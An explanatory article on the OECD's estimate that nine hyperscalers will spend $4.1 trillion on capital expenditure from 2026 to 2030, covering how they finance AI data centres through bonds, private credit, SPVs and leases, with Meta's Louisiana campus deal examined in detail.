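# The OECD's estimate that nine technology firms will invest $4.1 trillion by 2030

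## What the OECD said and the terms it rests on

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes a study of the world's debt markets every year. It released the latest, the *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026), on 4 March 2026. Most of the report concerns governments and their creditors, but one part estimates that the capital expenditure of nine large technology firms will total $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on assets that last more than a year, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The OECD also expects the nine firms to sell about $1.2 trillion of bonds over those five years to help pay for this spending.

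The nine firms are Alibaba, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent are Chinese, and the other seven are American. The OECD calls all nine "hyperscalers", a word for companies that run very large data centres. Other institutions define the word differently. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, uses it only for big US technology firms. Two totals for "the hyperscalers" may well therefore cover different companies.

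The OECD works with over 100 countries and describes itself as a global policy forum. It gathers statistics and advises governments, but has no control over what companies such as Amazon build or how they pay for it. The third and latest edition of its Global Debt Report has one chapter each on government borrowing, corporate borrowing and who holds the resulting bonds. It excludes bonds issued by international bodies and by regional and local governments. The second chapter, *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* (2026), estimates the technology firms' investment at $4.1 trillion in order to work out how much debt they might issue.

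### What the $4.1 trillion counts

The total covers all the capital expenditure that analysts expect from the nine firms, including spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and Apple's shops. On 5 March, Business Today's *AI expansion to drive surge in corporate borrowing reshaping global debt markets* (2026) mistakenly described the $4.1 trillion as money "to build AI infrastructure and related technologies". The mistake is easy to make because the OECD presents the number in a discussion of how debt markets will finance AI, and AI is the main reason these firms' spending has jumped. But the OECD does not separate AI spending from the rest, so the total can't be used to work out how much the firms will spend on AI. The total also excludes a good deal of AI investment by chipmakers, energy suppliers and data-centre developers, which the OECD discusses separately.

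The OECD's own wording causes a second confusion, about whose forecast this is. The OECD writes in its executive summary that the nine companies "have forecasted" the $4.1 trillion, and in its press release that they "have projected" it. Mara Monti repeated the press release's version in *OECD, debt rises to record level of $109 trillion*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. But in the chapter that presents the data, the OECD attributes the total to "consensus estimates", which are averages of the forecasts that financial analysts publish for a company. The chapter is the better guide because the OECD documents its data and method there. The OECD had no 2030 estimate for three of the nine firms and filled the gap with an assumption, which would be strange if the companies had supplied the numbers.

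The $4.1 trillion is the sum of outside analysts' forecasts of the nine firms' spending, as they stood in early 2026. No company has committed to it, and the OECD did not derive it from its own model of future demand for computing. The OECD does make its own forecasts elsewhere in the report. For example, it estimates corporate bond sales in 2026 using a rule of thumb that links each year's sales to the amount of old debt falling due. Analysts often revise their spending forecasts, usually after a company reports its results, and they have revised these upwards since March.

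The $4.1 trillion is a five-year total, which averages $820 billion a year. The OECD compares the total with the capital expenditure of all non-financial companies in the United States in 2025, which was just above $3 trillion, and finds it about 36% larger. It is easy to miss that this compares five years of spending with one. The nine firms' average annual spending is roughly 27% of the American figure. That percentage indicates scale rather than a share of US spending, since two of the firms are Chinese and the seven American firms also build abroad.

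### How a company pays for what it builds

In a year of ordinary business, a hypothetical firm collects cash from its customers, pays its suppliers, staff and taxes, and has 100 left. That 100 is its operating cash flow. The firm normally spends 40 a year on new buildings and machines, which is its capital expenditure. Subtracting this from operating cash flow leaves 60 in free cash flow, which the firm can pay to its shareholders or put in the bank.

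Now suppose the firm raises its capital expenditure to 130 to build data centres, while the business still brings in 100. Free cash flow falls to minus 30. The firm hasn't made a loss, and its reported profit may hardly change at first, because customers pay as much as before and accountants spread the cost of the new buildings over the years the firm uses them. But it has to find 30 from somewhere other than this year's business. The OECD uses the ratio of free cash flow to capital expenditure to measure how well a firm can invest without outside money. For the invented firm, the ratio drops from 1.5 to about minus 0.2.

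The missing 30 can come from several places:

- **Savings.** If the firm banked the 60 from its last normal year, it can cover the gap for two years. After that the money is gone.
- **Shares.** The firm can sell new shares for 30. It never has to pay this money back, but the existing owners now hold a smaller slice of the company.
- **Bonds.** A bond is a promise to pay interest and to return the sum borrowed on a fixed date. Investors can sell it on to one another, so the firm's creditors may change many times before it repays.
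- **Loans.** A bank can lend the 30. For very large sums a group of banks lends together, in what is known as a syndicated loan. Investment funds and similar lenders make loans too, outside the banks and the public bond markets, and this is private credit.
- **Leases.** Another company can build 30 worth of data centre and rent it to the firm. The firm's own capital expenditure is then only 100 and its free cash flow is zero, which looks healthier. It has nonetheless promised to pay rent for years.

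Leases make it harder to judge a firm by its capital expenditure. Two firms using identical data centres can report quite different amounts if one owns the building and the other leases it.

Several of the nine are now close to the position of the invented firm. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) finds that the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle exceeded $400 billion in 2025, more than four times the roughly $97 billion they spent in 2020. Projections for 2026 put it above $800 billion, which would exceed the five firms' combined operating cash flow for the first time. The BIS found that corporate bonds have been the main source of outside money for the big American firms. In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected debt to take over from operating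 cash flow as AI investment grows, with private credit playing a rapidly increasing part.

A company with plenty of free cash flow may still borrow, for example to buy back its own shares or to replace a bond that is falling due, so a bond sale doesn't prove that the company's cash has run out.

### What the firm owes, and at what price

Say the invented firm covers its gap with five-year bonds worth 30. If its government pays 4% a year to borrow for five years and the firm pays 4.8%, the difference of 0.8 percentage points is the firm's credit spread. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so this spread is 80 basis points. The firm pays 1.44 a year in interest, of which 0.24 comes from the spread.

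The spread depends partly on how likely investors think the firm is to fail to pay. Rating agencies publish opinions on that likelihood. The OECD puts the grades of the three leading agencies, S&P, Moody's and Fitch, on a common scale of 21 steps. The top ten steps, from AAA down to BBB-, are investment grade, meaning debt that the agencies judge unlikely to default. Many insurers and funds have rules that limit how much debt rated below investment grade they may hold. The nine firms are mostly very profitable and highly rated, so they are among the borrowers that bond investors worry about least.

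A narrow spread means that a company can borrow cheaply, but it doesn't always mean that the company is a safe borrower, because other things affect spreads too. Investors want more interest on a bond that is hard to resell, and less when they are more willing to take risks. A spread also narrows if the government's borrowing costs rise and the company's don't. At the end of 2025, 1.6% of the companies in the global bond index that the OECD studied had bonds trading at a negative spread, meaning that investors accepted a lower return from the company than from the government it is measured against. The companies' safety alone doesn't easily explain this.

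Leverage is a firm's debt relative to its size, which analysts measure by its assets, the shareholders' stake or yearly earnings. Measured against yearly operating cash flow, the invented firm's first 30 of bonds gives it a leverage of 0.3, which is very low. If it borrows to cover the same gap every year for five years, it will owe 150, or one and a half years of cash flow, plus anything it borrows to pay interest. The OECD judged the nine firms' leverage to be generally low at the start of 2026. They can therefore borrow much more before their debt looks heavy next to that of ordinary companies, which is one reason the OECD expects them to make up a growing share of the bond market.

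In the sixth year, the invented firm's first bonds fall due. It needs 30 for that year's gap and another 30 to repay the old bondholders, so it sells bonds worth 60. Its gross issuance, which counts every bond it sells, is 60. Its net issuance, which subtracts the debt it repays, is 30, and only this figure measures how much more the firm owes.

Gross bond issuance is much larger than net issuance because most new bonds replace old ones. Companies worldwide sold $6.8 trillion of bonds in 2025, while the outstanding bond debt of investment-grade companies, which do most of the borrowing, grew by $768 billion. The $1.2 trillion of bonds that the OECD expects the nine firms to sell is a gross figure. It is based on the ratio of their past bond sales to their capital expenditure and does not subtract what they will repay over the period.

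### The size of the corporate debt market

At the end of 2025, companies owed $59.5 trillion in the debt markets the OECD measures, with $36.4 trillion in bonds and $23.1 trillion in syndicated loans. These sums include the debts of banks and other financial companies, which borrow as part of their business. Non-financial companies, including the nine technology firms, owed $17.2 trillion of the bonds. The total excludes private credit, a much smaller market whose funds managed $1.8 trillion in June 2025 and had yet to invest 28% of it. News reports on the OECD's findings often led with $109 trillion, which combines government and corporate bonds and excludes loans.

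The $1.2 trillion is about 3% of all corporate bonds outstanding, or 7% of those of non-financial companies. But spread evenly over the five years, it would mean the nine firms selling $240 billion of bonds a year, about twice the record $122 billion they sold in 2025.

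## Up to 2025: from spending their own cash to selling bonds

Until 2025, technology companies paid for most of their growth out of their own earnings, and for two decades they needed little physical investment. In 2024 the median technology firm put 2.2% of its sales into capital expenditure. According to the OECD, technology has had the lowest ratio of any industry since 2003. The ratio was higher in the early 2000s, when the industry was still building its telecommunications networks and early data centres.

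The ratio is low because of what these companies sell. A carmaker needs roughly twice the factory to sell twice as many cars, but a software company can make another copy of a finished program at almost no cost. Search advertising is similar, since the thousandth advertiser uses the software written for the first. The main cost is engineers. Accountants mostly treat their wages as a running expense, which lowers operating cash flow but doesn't count as capital expenditure, so the 2.2% leaves out much of what an ordinary person would call investment. Even after paying the engineers, the firms had plenty of cash left. Technology had one of the highest ratios of free cash flow to capital expenditure of any industry, and the nine firms were well above the technology average.

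Many technology companies did sell bonds when interest rates were low, but they mostly used the money to buy back shares or add to their savings rather than to build, according to Patkar, Tyler and colleagues (2025) in *Bridging a $1.5tr Data Center Financing Gap*, a report for the bank Morgan Stanley. Between late 2018 and late 2021, yields on investment-grade technology bonds fell by almost two percentage points, and the amount outstanding grew by more than half. Debt varied widely between companies. In July 2025 Oracle had $80 billion of bonds in the main index of American investment-grade debt and Apple had $75.5 billion, both close to AT&T, the largest non-financial borrower, while Alphabet had $16 billion.

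### What AI added to the bill

AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which carry out many simple calculations at once. Training a large model takes thousands of these chips in one place. They are expensive, and they use so much power and give off so much heat that a building full of them needs heavier electrical equipment and stronger cooling than one full of ordinary servers. Most existing data centres are poorly suited to them because their owners designed the buildings for cloud computing, the renting out of ordinary computing power and storage. The OECD, citing Goldman Sachs, puts cloud computing at 58% of current demand, compared with 13% for AI.

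Builders measure a data centre by the power it can draw, in megawatts. For an AI data centre in the United States, Patkar and colleagues estimate about $12 million per megawatt for the land, building, cooling and cabling, and about $17 million for the chips and servers. For an ordinary data centre the two figures are about $10 million and $7 million. A 100-megawatt AI data centre therefore costs about $2.9 billion, compared with about $1.7 billion for an ordinary one, and chips and servers account for most of the difference.

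These sums don't include power stations and power lines, which the same analysts expected to cost at least another $300 billion worldwide by 2028. Even with funding, new power supply takes years to come online. American power projects completed in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations, up from less than two years in 2008.

Amazon raised its capital expenditure by 65% in 2025, from $77.7 billion to $128.3 billion. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said in the company's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that the vast majority of its capital expenditure went on technical infrastructure, with about 60% of that on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. Meta spent the least of the three but the most relative to its revenue (Meta, 2026).

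| Firm | Capital expenditure, 2025 | Revenue, 2025 | Capital expenditure as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128.3 billion | $716.9 billion | 18% |
| Alphabet | $91.4 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $201 billion | 36% |

The three figures aren't perfectly comparable, because Amazon subtracts what it gets from selling equipment and from incentives, and Meta includes repayments on some of its leases. They total $292 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the total for the three companies plus Microsoft and Oracle at more than $400 billion, which leaves over $100 billion for Microsoft and Oracle.

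In 2025, most of the nine firms raised capital expenditure as a share of revenue well above its historical average. The OECD reports that in some cases the share rose more than tenfold and exceeded that of utilities, which own power plants, pipes and grids and have traditionally invested very heavily.

Amazon's free cash flow fell from $38.2 billion to $11.2 billion in 2025, even though its operating cash flow rose by 20% to $139.5 billion. Its ratio of free cash flow to capital expenditure dropped from about 0.5 to 0.09. Alphabet was much better placed, with $73.3 billion of free cash flow and a ratio of 0.8.

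Simone Lenzu, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, writes in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) that America's largest technology firms spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the results above. One quarter can look worse than a full year, but Amazon and Alphabet both had cash left over for 2025 as a whole, and Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the five big American spenders will invest more than they earn from operations only in 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues found, more mildly, that the same five firms' free cash flow had fallen below their capital expenditure. A firm that earns 100 from operations and invests 60 has a free cash flow of 40, which is less than it invests, but it has no need to borrow.

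### The bond sales of autumn 2025

Oracle went first, selling $18 billion of bonds on 24 September 2025 in six parts, including one that it doesn't have to repay for 40 years. Bloomberg's *Oracle Raises $18 Billion in Second-Biggest Bond Sale This Year* (2025) reported nearly $88 billion of orders and a spread of 1.37 percentage points over US government debt on the 40-year bond. Only the confectionery company Mars had sold more bonds in a single sale that year. Part of the appeal was that Oracle already had customers for the data centres it was going to build. A commentator named Schiffman told Treasury & Risk (2025) that "contracts are in place".

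The largest of those contracts, worth $300 billion, was to supply computing to OpenAI, and it soon became a reason for worry. The buyers of the September bonds later suffered heavy losses, according to the trade publication IFR, and a group of investors sued Oracle, alleging that it had misled them about how much more it would need to borrow to fulfil the contract.

Meta followed on 30 October by selling $30 billion of bonds. The Standard's *Alphabet's debt raise fuels forecasts for record year in corporate bond sales* describes this as the largest high-grade bond sale ever for a purpose other than a merger or takeover. Investors ordered $125 billion of the bonds, beating the $120 billion record that the pharmacy chain CVS had held since 2018, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Jumbo Bond Sale Draws Record $125 Billion of Orders* (2025). Meta's shares fell by as much as 14% the same day because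 shareholders disliked how much the company planned to spend on AI, Treasury & Risk (2025) reported.

The two reactions are compatible. Bondholders only need Meta to stay solvent, and its advertising business could pay the interest even if the AI spending were wasted. Shareholders have much more to lose from waste because they own what is left after the spending.

Alphabet sold $17.5 billion of dollar bonds and €6.5 billion of euro bonds at the start of November. The Star's *Alphabet sells US$25bil bonds* (2025) reported about $90 billion of orders. The longest dollar bond runs for 50 years, and strong demand pushed its spread down from the 1.35 percentage points first suggested to 1.07.

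Amazon was the last to sell, on 17 November, with its first dollar bonds in three years. It planned to raise about $12 billion and sold $15 billion. Orders reached about $80 billion, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Attracts About $80 Billion of Orders for US Bond Sale*. Microsoft last sold bonds in 2017, according to the debt-market news service 9fin.

These sales add up to $88 billion, counting Alphabet's euro bonds as $7.5 billion. That matches the OECD's figure for a 54-day period late in the year, which is exactly the time from Oracle's sale to Amazon's. The nine firms sold $122 billion of bonds in all of 2025, more than three times their yearly average since 2000.

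A very similar figure, easily confused with the OECD's, was already circulating in November. Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of America estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had issued $121 billion in debt, against an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years. The two totals are close by coincidence. Bank of America covered five firms and included $27 billion that a company owned by the investment firm Blue Owl had borrowed for a Meta data centre in Louisiana, while the OECD covered nine firms and counted only bonds that they issued directly. Without the Louisiana project, Bank of America's figure is $94 billion.

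The OECD calculates that the nine firms' $122 billion was 45% of all bonds sold by technology firms worldwide, which implies a total of about $270 billion. Reuters' *AI spending spree drives global tech debt issuance to record high* (2025) gives a total of $428.3 billion by early December, using Dealogic data, which would make the nine firms' share only 28%. Dealogic presumably counts more companies as technology firms. On either measure the nine accounted for a large share of their industry's borrowing, but the $122 billion was equivalent to no more than 15% of what investment-grade American non-financial companies sold that year. The OECD concludes that the wider market absorbed it without trouble, although investors did demand a higher premium from some firms. By mid-November, Oracle's spread had widened by 48 basis points.

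Most of these firms still had plenty of cash when they borrowed. Alphabet finished 2025 with $126.8 billion in cash and securities it could easily sell. In a note reported by The DESK, Bank of America's strategists judged that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft could all cover their capital expenditure from operating cash flow. But Amazon also listed acquisitions and share buybacks among the uses for its bond money, and Alphabet was about to announce plans to roughly double its capital expenditure in 2026. Investors were keen to lend at around 5%, so the firms could borrow and keep their savings for later. Oracle was the clearest exception, because it had taken on a contract far larger than its own business could fund.

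### Two forecasts of a turn to debt

Analysts had expected more borrowing, but they were wrong about the form it would take. In July 2025, two months before Oracle's sale, Patkar and colleagues forecast that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. They expected data centres' power needs to more than triple between 2023 and 2028, and multiplied the new capacity by its cost per megawatt. That gave $1.6 trillion for chips and servers and $1.3 trillion for everything else. They assumed that the big technology companies would pay $1.4 trillion out of their cash flow, leaving $1.5 trillion for outside investors to provide.

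This gap, which is often quoted, including by the OECD, comes mostly from building by others, such as developers who put up data centres and lease them out. It can be mistaken for a shortfall in the big companies' own budgets, but Morgan Stanley expected those companies to earn almost $3 trillion from operations over the four years and to spend $1.6 trillion on capital expenditure. In principle, they could have paid for all of their own spending and had more than $1 trillion left.

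The analysts split the $1.5 trillion as follows:

- $800 billion from private credit;
- $350 billion from private equity, venture capital, governments and banks;
- $200 billion from bonds sold by technology companies;
- $150 billion from securities backed by data centres or the rent on them.

All but the $350 billion is debt, which is the basis for the OECD's statement that debt markets would supply 77% of the outside money. Patkar and colleagues admitted to "some guesswork" in the breakdown. They estimated the two smallest parts, then split the rest 70 to 30 between private credit and other sources because that is a typical mix of debt and equity in construction projects.

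The companies turned to bonds years earlier than Morgan Stanley had expected. Its figure of $200 billion for company bonds was an estimate of what they would be willing to borrow, which was less than they could. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon alone had room for over $500 billion of extra debt before they reached the levels at which the rating agency S&P might downgrade them. But the analysts thought that shareholders would dislike large debts for an unproven investment, so they expected the companies to rely on cash and leases at first and turn to bonds towards 2028. Instead, Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon sold $88 billion of bonds within about four months of the report. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the $200 billion was meant to be net of repayments and the $88 billion is gross.

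Big technology firms had already turned to bonds by 7 January 2026, when the BIS published a bulletin explaining the shift. Aldasoro and colleagues show that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had long carried much less debt relative to their assets than other American companies outside finance. Their capital expenditure then grew in dollars and as a share of revenue, while free cash flow shrank at some of them. Selling shares was an unattractive way to make up the difference, because AI share prices swing a lot, companies can sell new shares on good terms only for short periods, and existing owners would have to give up part of their stake to fund projects that take many years to pay back.

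Debt, by contrast, lets a company spread the cost over time and match its repayments to the long life of a data centre. That match is closer for the building than for the equipment inside it. The bulletin uses a rule of thumb that the building makes up a quarter of the cost of a new data centre and the computing equipment three quarters. Chips last far less time than the 40- and 50-year bonds that Oracle and Alphabet sold, so the companies will have to replace the equipment many times before those bonds fall due. This may not matter much for firms with large and varied earnings, since they repay bonds out of the whole business. It matters more to a lender whose repayment depends on a single data centre.

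### Private credit

Data centres carry some risks that banks and ordinary bond investors don't like to take. Construction can overrun, the power may arrive late, and the whole building may depend on one tenant. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that private credit suits such projects because the lender and borrower negotiate directly, can agree on unusual terms and change them later if something goes wrong.

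Private lending to AI companies jumped in 2025. The OECD, using data from the research firm Preqin, counts $59 billion of deals, nearly seven times the 2024 total and $17 billion more than in 2022, the second-highest year. AI's share of the value of all private credit deals rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The total for all industries rose from $97 billion to $174 billion, so AI accounted for roughly two thirds of the growth. The number of deals didn't rise much, but the deals were far larger, so a few big ones could substantially raise or lower the total.

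The BIS economists use another database, PitchBook, and measure outstanding loans. They find that AI companies owed over $200 billion, almost 8% of all such lending, up from less than 1%. Their category is broad because it includes firms that PitchBook files under "Big Data" and "Cloud Tech". The average private credit fund had only about 5% of its lending in AI.

AI companies borrowed on much the same terms as other borrowers. They paid a spread of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the others. Their loans ran for about the same time, and lenders asked for collateral about as often. Only the size differed, averaging $169 million for AI companies and $90 million for other borrowers. Aldasoro and colleagues see a conflict between these terms and AI companies' share prices, which implied exceptional future profits. In their view, either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders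 were expecting too much.

High share prices and average loan spreads could both be right if a few AI companies become enormously valuable and a normal number go bust. A lender is owed only its money and interest however well the borrower does, so it doesn't gain from exceptional profits. The borrowers also differ from the firms whose shares had risen most. Their typical loan was $169 million, less than 1% of what Meta raised in one day.

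Forecasts of how much private credit will grow differ widely. The BIS economists expect AI companies to owe private credit funds $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030, while Morgan Stanley forecast $800 billion of new financing by 2028. Much of the gap comes from how they define private credit. The BIS figure covers only loans that the funds make directly, while Morgan Stanley's also includes high-grade bonds placed privately with a few large investors, such as the $27 billion bond for Meta's Louisiana data centre.

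## From October 2025: borrowing through separate companies and leases

A special purpose vehicle (SPV) sold the $27 billion bond for Meta's Louisiana data centre. An SPV is a separate company that exists to own one project and borrow for it. Because Meta did not sell the bond, it does not appear among Meta's debts, and the OECD leaves it out of its $122 billion total for 2025. The OECD warns that this total probably understates the nine firms' borrowing. Adding the bond would raise the total by 22%, to $149 billion.

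Suppose a firm wants a data centre that costs 30. If it sells bonds and builds the centre itself, its accounts show 30 of new debt and 30 of capital expenditure. It could instead form a joint company with an investment fund, putting in 6 while the fund provides the other 24. The fund borrows most of its share through an SPV, and the joint company builds the data centre and rents it to the firm. A firm must include in its accounts the debts of companies it controls, but it usually doesn't control a venture in which someone else owns 80%. Its accounts therefore show an investment of 6 and no new debt.

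The firm still pays for the building through its rent, which covers the SPV's interest and repays the bonds. Lenders agree to this because the tenant is large and profitable. Markus' Academy's *Stijin Van Nieuwerburgh on AI Data Centers* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Columbia economist, likens data-centre leases to corporate bonds because in both cases the investor relies on a company to keep making payments.

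### How Meta and Blue Owl divided the Louisiana project

Meta started building the campus, which it calls Hyperion, in December 2024 as its only owner. The site is in Richland Parish and will draw about 2 gigawatts of power, 20 times as much as a 100-megawatt data centre. In October 2025 Meta brought in funds run by Blue Owl. The OECD describes the arrangement that resulted:

1. Meta and the Blue Owl funds formed a joint venture with about $29 billion of committed funding. The Blue Owl funds committed $23 billion for 80% of it. A Meta subsidiary, Iris Crossing, committed the other $6 billion for 20%.
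2. Beignet Investor, an SPV that belongs to a Blue Owl subsidiary, sold $27 billion of bonds. This money makes up most of what the Blue Owl funds committed.
3. Laidley, a subsidiary of the joint venture, owns the campus and will operate it.
4. Meta will rent the campus from 2029, when construction should be finished. Beignet will repay its bondholders gradually between then and 2049.

Beignet is "bankruptcy remote", so Blue Owl's creditors should not be able to claim its assets if Blue Owl fails. The bondholders have no general claim on Meta and depend on Meta's promises in its contracts with the venture.

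Beignet borrowed about $4 billion more than the Blue Owl funds committed to the venture, probably to cover interest until Meta starts paying rent. The bonds pay 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year, and the rent doesn't start for more than three years.

In the March 2026 draft of his paper, Van Nieuwerburgh says that Blue Owl paid only about $2.5 billion for its 80%. This is consistent with the OECD's $23 billion, most of which is borrowed. He calculates that debt makes up 90% of the project's value, compared with 25% for Meta itself at the end of 2025, based on the book value of Meta's equity. But he treats Beignet as the joint venture, whereas in the OECD's account it only holds Blue Owl's side. Including the $6 billion that Meta put in without borrowing through Beignet would bring the share of debt closer to 80%, the top of the range that Van Nieuwerburgh considers normal for data-centre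 buildings. The project may therefore be less unusual than his 90% suggests. Still, the owners have put in little compared with the lenders, and a moderate fall in the value of the campus could wipe out their stake.

### What happens if Meta leaves

Van Nieuwerburgh writes that Meta "has committed to five successive four-year leases", but Meta's filings, quoted in Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), describe a weaker commitment. Meta has committed to four years, for about $12.3 billion of rent in total, with options to renew for up to 20 years. It can therefore leave in 2033, 2037, 2041 or 2045, and it can give up some buildings and keep others.

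Few investors would lend for 24 years against four years of rent, so Meta added a residual value guarantee, a tenant's promise to pay the owner if a building is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. The agreed sum for the whole campus starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, until 2045, which is Meta's last chance to leave before the final lease.

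Suppose Meta leaves in 2033, when the guaranteed sum has fallen to $24 billion and Beignet still owes its bondholders $23 billion. AI companies no longer want such buildings, and the campus sells for $12 billion, half the guaranteed sum. If the bondholders are first in line for the money, the losses fall as follows:

- **Meta** pays the missing $12 billion. It also loses most of the $6 billion it invested in the venture.
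- **The bondholders** get their $23 billion back. Without the guarantee they would have had only the $12 billion from the sale, and would have lost almost half of what they were owed.
- **The Blue Owl funds** share the remaining $1 billion with Meta, so they lose most of their own money, apart from any profits the venture has already paid them.

If the campus sold for more than $24 billion, Meta would owe nothing. In this example, leaving costs Meta about as much as four more years of rent at the original rate. Meta would therefore have little reason to leave just to save on rent, but it might leave to avoid filling the buildings with new chips, which cost more than the buildings.

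Meta also pays if the campus costs more than planned or opens late, according to the slides for Van Nieuwerburgh's talk *Data Centers* (2026). The bondholders' main remaining risk is that Meta can't or won't honour its promises. An AI slump that halved the value of the campus would hurt Meta too, but $12 billion is only 6% of its 2025 revenue. The guarantee also applies only if "certain other conditions are met", which could lead to legal disputes. S&P rated the bonds A+, one step below Meta's own debt, which suggests that it saw them as nearly as safe as lending to Meta.

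### The extra interest

If lending to Beignet is nearly as safe as lending to Meta, borrowing this way was expensive for Meta. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the 6.58% yield was at least one percentage point higher than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, and that the difference adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bond. Meta pays this extra interest through its rent. The September version of the paper repeats the estimate, according to *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026), an article on the news site Axios.

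The slides give more specific figures, a gap of 1.2 percentage points and a cost of $5.7 billion. At that rate, a one-point gap would cost $4.75 billion, slightly less than the paper's $5 billion. The total is plausible for a bond of this size, since 1.2 points on $27.3 billion of debt is about $330 million a year at first, and the amount shrinks as Beignet repays the bonds. Meta would pay the $5.7 billion over more than 20 years, so it is worth a good deal less in today's money.

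The bonds' price rose from 100 to 110 after the sale, which suggests that Beignet could have borrowed more cheaply. The rise pushed the yield down to 5.68%. If the yield on Meta's own bonds had stayed the same, the gap between the two would have shrunk from 1.2 points to 0.3. The investment manager PIMCO, which had bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, made about $2 billion. Meta got no benefit from the lower yield, because the interest on the bonds is fixed.

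Part of the gap may have arisen because the bonds are hard to resell. Beignet sold them privately to large investors, and the main Bloomberg indices exclude them, so funds that track those indices don't need to buy them. Beignet also doesn't have to file annual accounts with the US securities regulator, so investors have less information about it.

### Why Meta might accept the cost

Van Nieuwerburgh's main explanation is Meta's share price. Investors value Meta like a fast-growing software company, and they pay much less for each dollar of profit at companies that own a lot of heavy equipment. If Meta can keep data centres and debt out of its accounts, it may keep the higher valuation. Meta was worth about $1.64 trillion in late February 2026, so a 0.35% fall in its share price would cost shareholders as much as the $5.7 billion of extra interest.

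But Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't measure whether the deal helped the share price, and there are reasons to doubt that it helped much. Meta disclosed the lease and the guarantee in its filings, so analysts could see them. It also sold $30 billion of bonds in its own name two weeks after Beignet's sale, which would be odd if it were trying to look free of debt. It is easier to believe a weaker version of the argument, that Meta was willing to report some new debt but not all of it at once.

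Flexibility is a more straightforward reason. The main equipment in a data centre lasts four to six years, according to Moody's. A four-year lease, unlike an ordinary 20-year one, lets Meta decide whether to keep using the building at about the time it has to replace the chips. By 2033 it may want fewer data centres, or a different kind. The guarantee makes leaving expensive if the campus has lost value, but Meta could leave without paying anything if other companies still wanted the campus.

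The arrangement also means Meta does not have to find $23 billion during construction. Meta could have raised the money more cheaply itself, but it had many other data centres to pay for, and lenders and shareholders might have become less patient as its own borrowing grew.

### What Moody's thinks the accounts leave out

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle had promised to pay $969 billion in future rent. Moody's found that $662 billion of this was for leases that had not yet begun, up from $231 billion a year earlier. These totals include some leases on things other than data centres. Companies report leases that have not begun in the notes to their accounts, and add them to their balance sheets as liabilities only when they begin. The $662 billion was 113% of the five firms' existing debt as Moody's measures it, but the leases will add less than that to their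 debt because Moody's will discount the future rents to today's value when it adds them.

Moody's argues that even $969 billion may be too low because of two accounting tests. A company includes the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood above 70%. A company records a payment under a residual value guarantee only if the payment is "probable", which requires that the lease will probably end and that the building will probably be worth less than the agreed sum.

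Suppose Meta sees a 60% chance that it will renew in 2033. That is too low for it to record the rent for the four years after that, and the 40% chance that it will leave is too low for it to record the guarantee. Meta therefore records neither, even though it expects either to pay more rent or to leave and perhaps owe billions. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". The accounts can indeed leave out both of the most likely ways for Meta to end up paying, but he goes a little too far when he says that one of the two liabilities is certain to materialise. Meta could leave and owe nothing if the campus had held its value.

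Meta applied the rules this way, stating in its 2025 accounts that payments under the guarantee "are not probable and therefore, no liability has been recorded". Moody's doesn't accuse Meta or the other firms of breaking any rules, and accepts that they can justifiably claim to be less than reasonably certain of renewing their leases, because they won't take over some of the buildings for two or three years and can't know what their AI plans will be years after that.

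There is also a good reason to leave out leases that haven't begun. GlobeSt (2026), a property news service, explains that under American accounting rules an obligation becomes a liability only once the other side has provided the service. If the landlord never finishes the building, the tenant may never owe the rent. For the same reason, a company doesn't record next year's wages as a debt, although it will almost certainly pay them.

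This is a fair defence of the accounts, but someone deciding whether to lend to Meta needs to know what it is likely to pay, even if the payment is not yet a liability. Moody's wants companies to publish updated estimates of what their guarantees might cost, and says it may add its own estimates to their debt. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that S&P had counted neither the later rents nor the guarantee as Meta's debt. The two agencies could therefore reach quite different figures for how much Meta owes.

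*The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that critics have compared the Louisiana deal with the hidden debts that helped cause the financial crisis of 2008. Banks before 2008 did also use separate companies to keep debts off their balance sheets, but many of those companies borrowed for a few weeks or months at a time and collapsed when lenders refused to renew the loans. Beignet has until 2049 to repay. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investment magazine, reports that an analyst named Arun had feared that many data-centre debts would fall due together, but worried less once developers began to sell such long bonds. He was still concerned that chips lose their value faster than the leases run out.

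### How large the promises had become by late 2026

Meta has since taken a 20% share in a second project, in Texas. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the expected combined cost of the Louisiana and Texas projects at $41 billion, of which Meta has agreed to invest 20%, or $8.2 billion. If Louisiana still accounts for about $29 billion, Texas will cost about $12 billion. Meta will start paying rent there in 2028, a year earlier than in Louisiana.

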